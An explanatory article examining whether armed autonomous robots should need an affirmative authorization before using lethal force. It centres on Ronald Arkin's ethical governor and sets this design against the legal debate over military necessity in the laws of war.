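# Military necessity as a required authorization for lethal force by robots

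## What does it mean for a robot to need an authorization to fire?

Some designs for armed robots require a human authority to order or approve an attack before the robot may use lethal force. They require this authorization even for targets that no rule protects. The best worked-out example is the ethical governor, a software component that the roboticist Ronald Arkin and his group at the Georgia Institute of Technology developed between 2007 and 2009. It sits between a robot's controller and its weapons and blocks any lethal action that does not satisfy its rules. Arkin's group linked the authorization requirement to military necessity, the legal principle that ties force in war to a legitimate military purpose.

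The requirement matters only when no human approves each shot. This fits the definition of lethal autonomy that Arkin adopts in a 2017 chapter for UNODA, the United Nations' disarmament office, which is the ability to attack a selected target without a human starting or confirming the attack. Arkin explains that to a roboticist, autonomy just means that people have delegated a decision to a machine they programmed beforehand. The definition doesn't imply that the machine has a mind or free will. But the people who delegate the decision have to settle in advance what the machine should do in cases nobody foresaw.

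### One truck, two designs

Suppose a robot aircraft of this kind is on patrol and correctly identifies a vehicle on a road as an enemy army truck. There is no hospital nearby, nobody in the truck has surrendered, and nothing in the law protects it. But the commander who wrote the robot's orders was thinking about an artillery battery ten kilometres away and did not mention trucks.

Whether the robot may fire on the truck depends on its design. In a prohibition-only design, the software checks a list of things the robot must not do, finds no entry that covers the truck, and leaves the robot free to fire. In a design that requires authorization, the software checks the same list with the same result, then searches for an order that covers the truck. There isn't one, so the robot may not fire.

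Two facts about any possible shot decide the matter: whether a rule forbids it and whether an order authorizes it. That gives four combinations.

| | An order authorizes the shot | No order authorizes the shot |
|---|---|---|
| **No rule forbids the shot** | Both designs may fire | The prohibition-only design may fire; the design that requires authorization may not |
| **A rule forbids the shot** | Neither design may fire | Neither design may fire |

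The designs differ only in the upper right-hand cell. In the bottom row, for example, both robots refuse to attack a hospital even if a commander orders it, because an order does not cancel a prohibition (leaving aside human overrides). Any argument for or against requiring authorization therefore has to be about encounters like the one with the truck.

It also follows that adding the requirement can only rule out shots. The first design allows a shot whenever no prohibition applies. The second allows a shot whenever no prohibition applies and at least one authorization does. The first design therefore allows every shot that the second allows.

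The table lists what each robot may do, and a robot that may fire need not do so. How much this matters depends on the rest of the machine. If engineers have built the controller to attack every enemy it recognizes, the robot will fire whenever it may, and only the missing authorization stops it from firing a missile at the truck.

Holding fire can do harm. The truck might be carrying shells that could kill soldiers the next morning. A commander who would have wanted the truck destroyed, but didn't think of it, gets a worse result from the second design than from the first.

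A programmer could make the first robot behave like the second by adding a prohibition on firing at anything that no order covers. That prohibition would be an authorization requirement under another name, and somebody would have to think of adding it. The choice between the two designs is therefore about what happens when the people writing the rules have left something out.

### The laws of war and the rules of engagement

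The robot's rules come from two places. One is the laws of war, also called international humanitarian law, which govern conduct in armed conflict. Ney (2020), writing as the US Defense Department's general counsel, called them "a body of international law specially adapted to war". They forbid, among other things, attacks on civilians, hospitals and soldiers who have surrendered. They bind all sides and change slowly.

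Rules of engagement are orders in which a military authority sets when, where, how and against whom its forces may use force in a particular operation. The same authority can change them overnight. A commander may make them stricter than the law but not looser, because an order cannot make a war crime lawful. For instance, a commander may confine all fire to one valley because refugees are moving through the next.

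According to Arkin, Wagner and Duncan in *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems*, the laws of war and related rules of engagement determine which lethal acts the robot must never commit. Only the mission requirements in the rules of engagement can oblige it to use lethal force, and they specify where and when. The software represents each rule as a constraint, which is a condition the machine can test. If the condition holds, a forbidding constraint blocks lethal action and an obligating constraint calls for it.

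American forces need more than a lack of evidence that a truck is civilian before they can conclude that no rule protects it. In July 2023 the Department of Defense announced, in *Defense Department Updates Its Law of War Manual*, fuller guidance on how to determine whether a person or object is a lawful target. According to *DoD’s law of war about-face is problematic for both civilians and warfighters* (2023), the change creates a legal duty to presume that people and objects are civilian unless the available information indicates that they are military objectives. The post calls the new duty a mistake that could endanger both civilians and soldiers. The manual is also one government's view of the law, and the course packet *Law of Armed Conflict* (2024) cautions students not to take it for an international consensus.

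Still, the presumption helps to place the truck in the table. If the robot has no information about whose truck it is, the truck is presumed civilian, a prohibition applies, and both designs hold fire. Only a truck that the information marks as military falls in the disputed cell. On paper, then, the authorization requirement adds protection only for lawful targets, people whom a soldier in the same position could shoot without committing a crime. In practice, a robot can mistake a farm truck for an army truck, which puts the farmer in the disputed cell too. A defender of the requirement therefore needs to give some reason for it other than that the law requires it.

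### Forbidden, permitted and obligatory

The requirement is easier to state with some vocabulary from deontic logic, which UNODA's chapter defines as "the moral logic of obligations, permissions and prohibitions". An act is forbidden if one must not do it, obligatory if one must do it, and permitted if it is not forbidden. An obligatory act is therefore also permitted, provided the rules don't contradict each other. Many permitted acts are not obligatory. For example, a driver at an ordinary junction may either turn left or drive on.

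Attacking the truck is optional in this sense, since no rule forbids it and no order requires it. Arkin's group excludes such acts from its design, which allows the robot to take a lethal action only when that action is obligatory.

Here "permitted" means only that no rule forbids the attack, whereas in ordinary speech it often means that somebody gave permission. The attack on the truck is permitted in this sense because no one wrote a rule against it. An authorization is an affirmative grant that an investigator could trace to a human authority. Arkin's version is especially demanding because it requires an obligation to attack. A weaker version might require only a commander's express permission. Either requirement would keep the robot from firing at the truck.

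When a robot's design prohibits lethal action by default, the robot may not take such action unless an authorization applies. This works like a guest list at a private party, where the host turns away anyone who isn't on the list. A bar might instead keep a list of banned customers and let in everyone else. Both lists will have mistakes, but if the bar's owner forgets to ban a troublemaker, the troublemaker gets in, while if the host forgets to invite a friend, the friend is kept out.

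The structure is the same for an armed robot, but the stakes are far higher. People who write prohibitions for a battlefield will not foresee everything on it, and a robot limited only by prohibitions may shoot anything they miss. If firing is prohibited by default, an oversight in the authorizations instead means that the robot holds fire on a target it should have been allowed to shoot. This is an advantage if wrongful killing is the worse error, but the advantage shrinks as the authorizations get broader. Had the commander ordered the robot to engage every enemy vehicle in the district, both designs would have permitted it to fire on the truck.

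Arkin and colleagues cite Klein's list of existing ideas for controlling armed unmanned vehicles, which includes both defaults. In one method, "command by negation", a human overseer monitors the vehicle's targeting and can override its weapons, which otherwise fire. In another, people locate and identify the target before the vehicle arrives, and the vehicle then waits for a "clear to fire" message. If no human acts, the vehicle can fire under the first method but not under the second.

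### Where the design came from

The ethical governor grew out of a project for the US Army Research Office called "An Ethical Basis for Autonomous System Deployment". Arkin's vita, *Ronald Craig Arkin*, lists a grant of $290,437 for the project, running from July 2006 to June 2009. Arkin told Communications of the ACM for its article *Ethical Robots* that the idea had been "a hard sell" and that the grant was far smaller than any the Defense Department had previously given his laboratory. The project consisted of a year surveying opinion, a year designing the system, and a year building and testing a prototype.

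*An Ethical Basis for Autonomous System Deployment* (Arkin, 2009), the final report to the Army, lists two objectives. The first was to survey soldiers, robotics researchers, policymakers and the general public about robots that kill. The second was to build an ethical code into a robot's controller so that it would follow the laws of war, the rules of engagement and the military's code of conduct. In the survey, 56% of respondents objected to an autonomous robot taking human life, and 66% wanted a robot to meet higher ethical standards than a soldier. The typical respondent was a young, educated man from America or Western Europe who liked technology, so these figures are not a guide to world opinion. But a design that makes a robot pass up lawful targets holds it to a stricter standard than the law's, which is roughly what 66% of respondents wanted.

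*The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* presents Arkin's argument that robots could eventually obey the laws of war better than human soldiers do, partly because a robot does not need to protect itself by shooting first when it is unsure of a target. The same article calls the laboratory's results "very preliminary and subject to major revision". The group tested the governor on a simulated unmanned aircraft, and it is unclear whether any military ever adopted it. "You just finish the project, hand it in, and get little or no feedback," Arkin told *Communications of the ACM*. Arkin's vita lists conference papers from 2025 and 2026 on how to measure the ethical performance of autonomous weapons.

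Arkin and colleagues state the requirement most bluntly in their 2009 paper on responsibility: "Permissibility alone is inadequate." A few lines earlier, however, they grant that permissibility alone might conceivably be enough, and say that they will require more anyway. Their stated reason is that explicit target requirements help to assign responsibility for a killing. If a robot limited only by prohibitions destroys the truck, the programmer can point out that the commander launched the robot, and the commander can point out that nobody ordered an attack on trucks. If the robot needs an order to fire, responsibility can be traced to whoever gave it.

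That is a fair argument, but it is about whom to blame afterwards. It does not show that fewer people will die wrongly.

### Three questions

Arkin's group justifies the requirement by appealing to military necessity, and treats an attack as necessary when the mission makes it obligatory. The appeal needs more support than the group gives it, because lawyers disagree about whether military necessity authorizes force or only restrains force that has some other basis. An order to attack also does not make the attack necessary, since a commander can order the destruction of a truck that has no military importance.

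Arkin's group represents a robot's authorization to fire as a single true-or-false variable, permission-to-fire, which controls its weapons. Someone still has to turn a commander's intention into conditions that software can test, and the robot's sensors have to detect correctly whether a potential target meets them.

An authorization can become outdated as the battlefield changes. Suppose that at dawn the commander had ordered the truck destroyed to keep ammunition from reaching the artillery battery. By noon the battery has surrendered. Both designs would let the robot fire, because the truck is still an enemy truck on the same road and the order is still in the robot's memory.

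## Does military necessity authorize force or restrain it?

Some lawyers treat military necessity as the reason armies may do things that would be crimes in peacetime. Others treat it as a limit, so that force that serves no military need is unlawful even against an enemy soldier. The first view is a problem for Arkin's design because, if necessity is a source of permission, the robot watching the truck may already have all the permission the law requires.

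### From the Lieber Code to the current manuals

The principle of military necessity first appeared prominently in the Lieber Code (*Instructions for the Government of Armies of the United States in the Field*), which the US War Department issued to the Union army in April 1863. The code was a national regulation, but later treaties drew on it. Article 14 required a militarily necessary measure to be both "indispensable for securing the ends of the war" and lawful under the laws and usages of war, so an officer could not use necessity as an excuse for breaking those rules.

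Under Article 15 of the Lieber Code, military necessity allowed killing or maiming armed enemies, killing other people when their deaths were an unavoidable by-product of the fighting, taking prisoners, destroying property, blocking roads, and cutting off food. Article 16 ruled out cruelty, torture to extract confessions, poison, the wanton devastation of a district, and hostile acts that made the return to peace needlessly difficult. Article 17 allowed an army to starve unarmed enemies, which modern law forbids, as the Library of Congress points out in *The Lieber Code* (2018).

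Articles 14 and 15 are hard to reconcile. Killing one particular sentry is rarely indispensable to winning a war, yet Article 15 covers "all direct destruction of life or limb" of armed enemies and contains no test for the individual case. Perhaps killing an armed enemy always counts as indispensable, or perhaps Article 14 sets a condition that each killing under Article 15 must meet. Lawyers still argue about this, mostly over newer texts.

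The code also contains something close to an authorization requirement. Article 44 forbids "all destruction of property not commanded by the authorized officer" in an invaded country, on pain of death. A Union soldier therefore needed an order to burn down a barn. Shooting a Confederate infantryman was different because, under Article 57, a man's killing and wounding in war are not individual crimes once a government has armed him and he has taken the soldier's oath.

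Five years later, at the Russian government's request, an all-military commission drafted the St Petersburg Declaration, which banned explosive projectiles weighing less than 400 grams. Dill and Shue, in *Limiting the Killing in War*, describe it as the first formal treaty to ban a category of weapon. According to the declaration's preamble, the only legitimate object of states in war is to weaken the enemy's military forces, and for that it is enough to disable as many men as possible. An army may thus disable any number of soldiers, but it may not use a weapon that adds suffering without disabling anyone further.

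Article 23(g) of the Hague Regulations, the 1907 rules for war on land, forbids an army to destroy or seize enemy property unless the needs of the war make this imperative. Soldiers therefore start without permission and gain it only when a need arises. But the article protects property, and it doesn't require anyone to find a need before shooting an enemy soldier.

Before the First World War, various German writers took necessity much further with the doctrine of *Kriegsraison*, which held that extreme necessity could deprive the laws of war of their binding force. Schmitt (2010), in *Military Necessity and Humanity in International Humanitarian Law*, recounts how the doctrine failed. Percy Bordwell, an early critic, warned in 1908 that if interpreted liberally, it would soon replace the laws of war. The doctrine met its end in 1948 with the Hostages case at Nuremberg, in which German generals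 pleaded necessity for killing civilians in reprisal.

The American judges rejected the plea. They held that necessity permits "any amount and kind of force" to make the enemy submit, but only subject to the laws of war, and that it never permits killing innocent inhabitants for revenge. They required the destruction of property to have some reasonable connection with overcoming the enemy's forces. They added that "International law is prohibitive law" to explain why necessity does not excuse breaking a rule. They weren't deciding whether everything outside the rules is allowed, so the remark doesn't settle whether a robot can be limited only by prohibitions.

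Under the current US Law of War Manual, military necessity "justifies" any measure "needed to defeat the enemy" quickly and efficiently, unless the law of war prohibits it. Britain's 2004 manual puts more emphasis on restraint. As the International Committee of the Red Cross quotes it in *Direct Participation in Hostilities* (2009), necessity permits "only that degree and kind of force" required to achieve the legitimate purpose of the conflict, with the least expenditure of life and resources.

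In most battles the two definitions would give the same result. They differ when force is otherwise lawful but pointless. If destroying the truck would achieve nothing, the British definition prohibits the attack, while the American definition fails to justify it but leaves open whether it needed a justification.

The gap is smaller than it appears, because American doctrine puts much of the restraint under a separate principle, humanity. A table in LSU Law's *Application of basic Law of Armed Combat (LOAC) principles* pairs necessity, which justifies force, with humanity, which forbids suffering or destruction that a legitimate military purpose does not require. An American officer therefore has to consult both principles to determine whether pointless force is lawful.

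### Necessity as a justification

Suppose, as the American definition suggests, that military necessity justifies every useful measure that no rule forbids. The truck belongs to the enemy's army, no rule protects it, and destroying it would weaken the enemy, so the robot may fire whether or not its commander had considered attacking trucks.

The problem with this view is that it gives necessity very little role. If the law consists of prohibitions, an attack that violates none of them needs no justification. Nor do soldiers need necessity as a defence for killings that would be crimes in peacetime, because the combatant's privilege already gives members of regular armed forces immunity from prosecution under national law for acts that comply with the laws of war. This immunity doesn't require a soldier to show that each shot was needed.

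The Martens clause, which governments put in the preamble of an 1899 Hague convention, also counts against the idea that whatever the rules leave out is allowed. In cases the treaties do not cover, it keeps people under the protection of custom, humanity and the public conscience. Schmitt generally opposes extra limits on soldiers, but he accepts that, because of this clause, the absence of a rule does not necessarily justify an act. The US manual likewise treats its general principles as a guide where no specific rule applies.

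This should worry anyone building a robot that treats every gap in its list of prohibitions as permission to fire. It doesn't help with the truck, however, because the law addresses enemy army trucks and lets armies attack them.

If necessity is a justification, requiring authorization is stricter than the law. Arkin's group is free to be stricter, as commanders often are, but it can't claim that the legal principle requires authorization. Its best argument is that whether force is "needed to defeat the enemy" is a judgment the robot cannot make, and that an order is evidence that a human has made it.

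Even this would not create the obligation to fire that Arkin's design requires. *Military necessity* (Hayashi, 2017), a doctoral thesis on how the laws of war take shape, describes military necessity as "normatively indifferent" in the chapter *Joint Satisfaction Thesis II*. It may permit or tolerate an act, but it does not command one. A commander may have several lawful ways to stop the truck's ammunition from reaching the front, and isn't obliged to choose any of them just because it would be useful.

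### Necessity as part of the rules

Schmitt himself thinks states already accounted for necessity when they wrote the rules. They wanted freedom to fight effectively but also wanted to protect their people, so each rule is a compromise between necessity and humanity. Soldiers apply the rule without weighing the two again, so necessity is not a separate limit on military operations. They may invoke necessity as an exception only where a treaty provides for it, as in Article 23(g).

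Schmitt admits in a footnote that he changed his position. His 1997 article treated necessity as a limit, as did a 1976 US Air Force pamphlet that remained official guidance until 2006. So humanitarian organizations did not recently invent the idea that necessity restrains lawful attacks.

Schmitt's practical worry is that the rules would become unpredictable if soldiers had to weigh necessity again in every case. Those who lost out from the weighing would stop respecting the rules, and nobody would know exactly what the rules were in the confusion of battle. The worry has some force for robots too, since a programmer needs conditions definite enough to test.

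Article 52(2) of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, limits attacks to military objectives. It is an example of a rule with necessity built into it. *Purposes and Basic Principles of the Law of War*, a US Army course text, quotes the article in full under the heading "Principle of Military Necessity or Military Objective", as if the two were the same.

An object has to pass two tests to be a military objective. Its nature, location, purpose or use must make an effective contribution to military action. Its total or partial destruction, capture or neutralization must also offer a definite military advantage "in the circumstances ruling at the time".

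Because of the closing phrase, an object can become a lawful target and stop being one without changing in appearance. A farmhouse from which enemy observers direct artillery contributes to military action through its use, and destroying it would leave the artillery without those observers. If the observers leave for good, the house becomes a civilian object again, though it looks the same from the air. An attacker who learns of the change in time must call off the attack.

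An army truck is a harder case because it is military by nature. If the artillery battery it supplies surrenders, the truck could still carry shells to another unit, so destroying it probably still offers an advantage. That advantage is hard to identify if every enemy unit in the region has surrendered.

The two tests apply only to objects. The law has no explicit test of military advantage for attacking enemy soldiers, who are lawful targets because of their status. Schmitt notes that an army may attack members of a state's armed forces at any time, unless they have surrendered or are out of the fight through wounds or capture. A soldier asleep in a barracks far from the front is therefore a lawful target, even if nobody can name the definite advantage in killing that soldier.

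For objects, Article 52(2) supports the authorization requirement better than the American definition does, because it prohibits attacking an object unless the object passes its tests. A camera may recognize a truck, but the advantage of destroying it depends on the state of the campaign, which a commander is much better placed to know. In 2023, the U.S. Department of Defense (now the Department of War) added a section to its manual on feasible precautions to verify that targets are military objectives. An order to attack a particular truck could record that someone took such precautions.

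But Article 52(2) does not require an order to fire. A prohibition-only robot could comply by treating every object as forbidden until it passes both tests. A human could supply the judgment about advantage as an input without ordering an attack. On Schmitt's view, once the truck passes, attacking it requires no further showing of need.

The claim that states have already done all the balancing is weak where there is nothing to balance. Balancing makes sense when an attack would be both useful and cruel, but some acts, as Hayashi's chapter observes, are both inhumane and unnecessary. When soldiers kill a helpless enemy for no reason, humanity counts against the killing and there is no military benefit to weigh against it. Schmitt answers that existing rules already cover these cases by protecting people who surrender or can no longer fight. The Red Cross thinks those rules fail to cover some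 pointless killings.

### Necessity as a further limit on each attack

In May 2009 the Red Cross published *Direct Participation in Hostilities*, guidance on when civilians who join the fighting lose their protection from attack. Nils Melzer, a Red Cross legal adviser, wrote it after a series of meetings with outside experts. The guidance is not legally binding, and *ICRC Guidance on Direct Participation in Hostilities* (2010) describes the discussions behind it as contentious and without consensus. The strongest disagreement was over Section IX, which covers how much force an attacker may use against people who have no protection from attack.

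The treaties withhold protection from certain people, such as enemy soldiers, but mostly do not regulate how much force an attacker may then use. Melzer argues that withholding protection from someone does not grant a right to kill that person "without further considerations". He fills this gap with necessity and humanity, which together limit lawful force to what is actually necessary for a legitimate military purpose in the circumstances, rather than allowing whatever the treaties do not expressly prohibit.

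This is very close to the idea behind Arkin's design, in which the absence of a prohibition isn't enough to authorize lethal force. Of the available legal positions, Section IX supports that idea most directly.

Melzer keeps the limit narrow. In large battles between organized armies, Section IX is unlikely to forbid anything that other rules allow. It matters more as an army gains control over the area where it operates. In one of the guidance's examples, an unarmed civilian in a restaurant uses a phone to send targeting information to an attacking air force. The civilian has probably lost protection from attack, but if the opposing side firmly controls the area, its forces may be able to make an arrest without extra danger to themselves or bystanders, and then they should not kill. Forces need not take additional risks to capture an armed adversary alive.

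Israel's Supreme Court had taken a similar position in a 2006 case about targeted killing, holding that the army may not attack a civilian who takes a direct part in hostilities if a less harmful means is available. The court was somewhat more demanding than Melzer about risk. It excused soldiers from attempting an arrest when the danger to their lives was too great, which implies that they may sometimes have to accept a smaller danger.

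W. Hays Parks, a lawyer in the US Defense Department's General Counsel's Office, took part in the consultations and became the guidance's best-known critic. The Lieber Institute's *Hays Parks and Direct Participation in Hostilities* credits Parks with significantly shaping legal doctrine on the subject. Parks subtitled a reply to Section IX "No Mandate, No Expertise, and Legally Incorrect", and called the theory "flawed beyond repair". Part of the complaint was procedural, since several experts said the section had arrived late and surprised them. Parks also argued that the section revived an idea of Jean Pictet, a former Red Cross vice president, that had been dormant for decades. Pictet had written that soldiers should, when they can, capture an enemy rather than wound him, and wound him rather than kill him.

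Schmitt objects that Section IX puts the burden on the wrong side. A fighter who wants to live can surrender, and the law then protects him. Under Section IX, his opponent must work out whether capture is feasible, probably in a hurry. Schmitt also points out that Additional Protocol I expressly requires attackers to choose methods that spare civilians but contains no equivalent for combatants. Armies often capture people they could lawfully kill, but Schmitt attributes this to policy, and a policy that states follow for their own reasons does not create law.

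The critics' strongest point is the lack of a treaty provision, which Goodman (2013), in *The Power to Kill or Capture Enemy Combatants*, largely concedes is a weakness of the guidance. Goodman seeks a firmer basis for the rule in Article 35 of Additional Protocol I, which prohibits methods of warfare that cause superfluous injury or unnecessary suffering. Goodman argues that killing a man is a superfluous injury if a unit can put him out of action just as easily by capturing him. Kevin Jon Heller disputed this interpretation in *A Response to Goodman About the (Supposed) Duty to Capture* (2013), published on the law blog Opinio Juris. *Wound, capture, or kill* (Schmitt, 2013) also disputes Goodman's article.

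Parks complained that no state practice supported Section IX, and Melzer replied that Parks had produced none implying a right to use manifestly excessive force. Goodman adds official statements, including one from 2011 in which John Brennan, then President Obama's counterterrorism adviser, said that the administration had an "unqualified preference" for capturing suspected terrorists and that its rules of engagement reflected this. Schmitt can still call that policy rather than law, but the distinction may matter less for a robot, since a robot that takes its authorizations from the rules of engagement would have to follow the restriction either way.

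Goodman's examples make the dispute easier to judge. In one, a special forces unit finds an enemy commander in the shower with his back turned. The soldiers could easily capture him, but they shoot him in the head. In another, an enemy fighter is stuck at the bottom of a well with a handgun and no provisions. The platoon above is in no hurry, but its officer orders soldiers to drop three grenades on the fighter.

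According to the Red Cross, nobody at the expert meetings claimed that soldiers could lawfully kill someone when there was manifestly no military necessity, or that they had to accept extra risk to spare that person. The practical disagreement is therefore smaller than Parks's subtitle suggests. Goodman's rejoinder to a later group of critics, *What the Critics of the “Lesser Evil” Rule (Still) Get Wrong*, makes the same limited claim that in some circumstances the law forbids killing an enemy combatant when there is no military need. The critics seem to have the better reading of the treaty text, but the Red Cross has the better view of what a decent army should allow, and a designer of robots is free to follow that view.

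In another of Goodman's examples, civilian leaders and commanders plan an operation weeks in advance and conclude that capturing the target would be militarily easier than killing him. They order the killing anyway, because holding him prisoner would harm diplomatic relations. The order is explicit, it comes from the proper authority, and investigators could trace it to named people. A robot that requires only authorization would carry it out. On Goodman's view the killing is unlawful, because it is authorized but not militarily necessary.

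So a robot that requires authorization doesn't automatically comply with Section IX. Much depends on who has to show whether killing is necessary, and Goodman describes two presumptions. Under a presumption of illegality, the attacker must show that the kind and degree of force is necessary. Under a presumption of legality, the attack is lawful unless someone shows that the force was unnecessary. The first presumption roughly corresponds to the robot design that needs a reason to fire, and the second to the design that needs a reason not to.

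Goodman also suggests that the duty might fall mainly on planners, because a soldier in the heat of battle can't be expected to decide whether wounding would be enough. This suits an authorization requirement well, since the person who writes the robot's orders has more time than a soldier under fire and could be required to explain, before the robot takes off, why the mission calls for killing. But the explanation would rest on the planner's expectations, while Section IX concerns the circumstances that actually prevail.

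### Necessary to fight an army, or to kill this soldier?

Dill and Shue agree with the Red Cross that necessity only restrains force. In their view, an attack must be militarily necessary and must separately comply with every other rule. They disagree with Section IX about what has to be necessary. They argue that the rule requires fighting enemy combatants as a class to be necessary, not killing any particular one.

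The argument begins with how little soldiers know about each other. A soldier cannot tell whether an enemy is a fanatic or a frightened conscript, so no workable rule can match the harm an enemy suffers to what he personally deserves. At best, the rules can limit killing overall. They cannot ban war outright and must leave at least one way to win, because armies would ignore rules that made winning impossible.

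Dill and Shue go back to the preamble of the 1868 St Petersburg Declaration. They take from it what they call the St Petersburg assumption, that an army can often win by directly weakening the enemy's military forces. Since this can be enough, nothing else needs to be allowed. On their view, an army may not bomb a city to break civilian morale, even if that would work faster. Necessity is judged against the goal of military victory in general, so the political aims of a particular war cannot make further attacks necessary.

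The restriction is tighter than the American definition in one respect. That definition refers to defeating the enemy quickly and efficiently, so an officer might argue that a strike is needed because it would shorten the war. Dill and Shue consider such efficiency arguments the most serious challenge to limiting killing in war, and they give the example of targeted killings of political leaders who have no military role. A designer who adopted their view would have to make a robot reject any order to kill such a leader, however senior the official who signed it.

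Their rule for combatants, however, is permissive. They acknowledge that killing as many soldiers as possible is often unnecessary and sometimes counterproductive, citing the body counts of the Vietnam War. How many deaths a victory requires is a practical judgment. But they doubt that the law can in general restrict the killing of combatants, and they defend the simple rule of engaging only combatants, which soldiers can follow. They admit that this leaves unprotected many people who have done nothing to deserve death. They write that the rules "need not be in the business of blessing what they do not prohibit".

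The difference from Section IX matters for how broadly a commander may authorize a robot to fire. Suppose a robotic aircraft is ordered to engage enemy soldiers anywhere in a valley. It finds one washing in a stream, unarmed, with a friendly platoon close enough to take him prisoner without danger. The order covers the shot, and Dill and Shue's rule does not forbid it, because he is a combatant. Section IX does forbid it, because the platoon could safely capture him instead. If the platoon were ten kilometres away, Section IX might allow the shot, since the aircraft could only fire or fly on, and sending troops to capture him could put them at risk.

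An authorization that covers every enemy soldier in the valley does not distinguish between these two cases. To respect Section IX, the commander would have to make the authorization conditional on facts that can change within minutes, such as where the platoon is, and the robot would need a reliable way to learn those facts before it fired.

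## How does the ethical governor make authorization a condition of firing?

In Arkin's design, the ethical governor checks facts like these just before the robot fires. Another part of the software, the behavioral controller, watches the surroundings and proposes actions, such as bombing a truck. The governor then allows or blocks each lethal proposal. Arkin took the name from James Watt's governor, which kept steam engines running within safe limits.

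Arkin, Ulam and Wagner, in *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems*, describe the governor as largely a "bolt-on component", so engineers could add it to a robot whose other software was already written. It only reacts to the controller's proposals. If the controller proposes nothing, the robot does not fire, even when it has been ordered to destroy the target.

### The 2007 formula

Arkin published the formal design in a 2007 Georgia Tech technical report, *Governing Lethal Behavior*. His final report to the Army lists its four recommendations. Engineers should use the governor to suppress unethical actions that the controller has already produced, design controllers that don't produce such actions, let the robot adjust its behavior after it has acted wrongly, and build a tool that advises operators of their responsibility for deploying the robot.

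Arkin calls the authorization rule the Obligated Lethality Requirement. The robot may use lethal force only if at least one constraint from the rules of engagement obliges it to do so in that situation. Under a closed-world rule, the robot may not use lethal force in situations that the constraints do not cover.

Combined with the prohibitions, the requirement gives a formula for permission-to-fire, the variable that controls the weapons. Permission-to-fire is true if and only if the shot respects every forbidding constraint and at least one obligating constraint is true. In symbols, if F is the set of forbidding constraints, O is the set of obligating constraints and s is the situation:

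PTF(s) ⇔ [for every f in F, the shot respects f in s] ∧ [for at least one o in O, o is true in s]

The sign ∧ means "and", so both halves have to hold.

The authorization requirement makes it safer to leave out an order, but it does much less about a missing prohibition. The robot may fire only if it satisfies every forbidding constraint and at least one obligating constraint. With no obligating constraints, it can never meet the second condition, so a fault that erased all its rules would make it hold fire. With no forbidding constraints, it meets the first condition automatically. If a fault erased only the prohibitions, the robot could therefore fire at anything its orders covered, including a column of enemy soldiers who had just surrendered.

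### What a constraint contains

In 2009 Arkin's group built a prototype of the governor in MissionLab, the laboratory's software for planning and simulating robot missions. The prototype stores each constraint as a record with seven fields. One of its prohibitions protects cultural landmarks:

| Field | What it is for | The landmark prohibition |
|---|---|---|
| Type | Marks the rule as a prohibition or an obligation | Prohibition |
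| Origin | Gives the source of the rule | Laws of war |
| Active | Switches the rule on or off for a mission | Active |
| Brief description | Labels the rule for human readers | Cultural Proximity Prohibition |
| Full description | Explains the rule to human readers | Text on protected buildings and monuments |
| Classification | Groups constraints so that the software can order them | Not given |
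| Logical form | States the condition that the software tests | The software has identified the target, and the target is near a cultural landmark |

The logical form of this prohibition is a condition that is true when the robot is about to break the rule. The set of forbidding constraints is therefore satisfied only if every condition in it is false. An obligating constraint, by contrast, is satisfied when its condition is true. If a programmer mistakenly required every forbidding condition to be true, the robot would fire only when doing so violated all its prohibitions.

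This way of coding the rules also affects what happens when the robot lacks information. If a cemetery is missing from the aircraft's map, the software never produces the statement that the target is near a landmark. If it treats a missing statement as false, as many logic programs do, it counts the shot as complying with the prohibition. For an obligating constraint, the same convention favors holding fire, because an order to engage enemy convoys does not apply to vehicles that the software can't establish are an enemy convoy.

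The authorization requirement can thus stop the robot from firing when it lacks information. This is a better argument for the requirement than the one about assigning blame, because it concerns which people the robot shoots. However, the robot can still be authorized to fire when missing information keeps it from detecting a violation. An order to attack groups of enemy soldiers, for example, still applies to a group in the unmapped cemetery.

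Arkin, Ulam and Wagner chose ordinary logic for the governor over deontic logic, the logic of duties and permissions, because the laws of war and rules of engagement state fairly clearly what they require and forbid. An obligation in the prototype is an ordinary condition with the word "obligation" in its type field, which leaves open whether a permission would work the same way. The record also has no field for a particular target or for when the rule ends.

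### Where the constraints are kept

The design has two stores of constraints. Long-term memory holds prohibitions that persist from one mission to the next, drawn from the laws of war and standing rules of engagement. Short-term memory holds the rules of engagement for the current mission, including further prohibitions and all of the obligations. Changing the laws of war in long-term memory requires two-key permission, meaning the approval of two people.

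A robot with only its long-term memory filled would therefore contain many prohibitions on shooting and no authorization to shoot anyone. A commander supplies the authorizations for each mission. This is sensible because a prohibition on bombing hospitals should outlast any campaign, while an order to attack convoys in one valley should end with the campaign it serves. It also means that most of the risk of careless drafting is in the part of memory that people rewrite most often.

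### From proposal to shot

The governor needs evidence before it can test any constraint. A module called the evidence generator turns sensor data, mission details, the controller's proposed action, and any available outside intelligence into short statements, for example that the target is inside a kill zone or near a medical facility. It posts these statements to a shared store called the evidence blackboard, where the software that applies the constraints reads them.

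The checking procedure is a loop that runs only while three conditions hold: someone has authorized the robot for lethal responses, military necessity exists, and someone has assumed responsibility. People must determine whether these conditions hold, largely through the approvals and acknowledgments that precede a mission, because no step in the procedure does so.

Inside the loop, the governor first checks whether the robot has identified the target well enough. The perception software reports a class, such as combatant, and its degree of certainty. The mission's planners set a certainty threshold for each class in advance. If the threshold for combatants were 95% and the software classified a man as a combatant with 90% certainty, the robot could not engage him, but it could move to get a better view.

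Arkin's group makes the large assumption that software will eventually identify targets accurately enough for the governor to work. Arkin, Ulam and Wagner acknowledge that in most situations this was beyond the technology of the time. The governor relies on the statements on its blackboard, so if one of them wrongly describes a farm truck as an enemy vehicle, the robot can kill the farmer even when the rest of the procedure runs perfectly.

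If the robot has identified the target, the governor checks whether the shot would violate any prohibition. If the shot is prohibited because the target has surrendered or is wounded, the robot asks friendly forces to take the target prisoner. If it is prohibited for another reason, the robot holds fire, reports the problem and replans.

When the shot violates no prohibition, the group's pseudocode carries the comment "permission given", which means only that no rule forbids the shot. Before the robot may fire, at least one obligating constraint must also be true. If none is, the robot does not engage the target and continues its mission.

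In the prototype's demonstration mission, the aircraft had authority to attack groups of enemy soldiers, small convoys and tanks, but not a single army truck. If a lone truck had driven through a kill zone with nothing protected nearby, the robot should have held its fire because it would have found no obligation to attack, whereas a robot limited only by prohibitions would have attacked.

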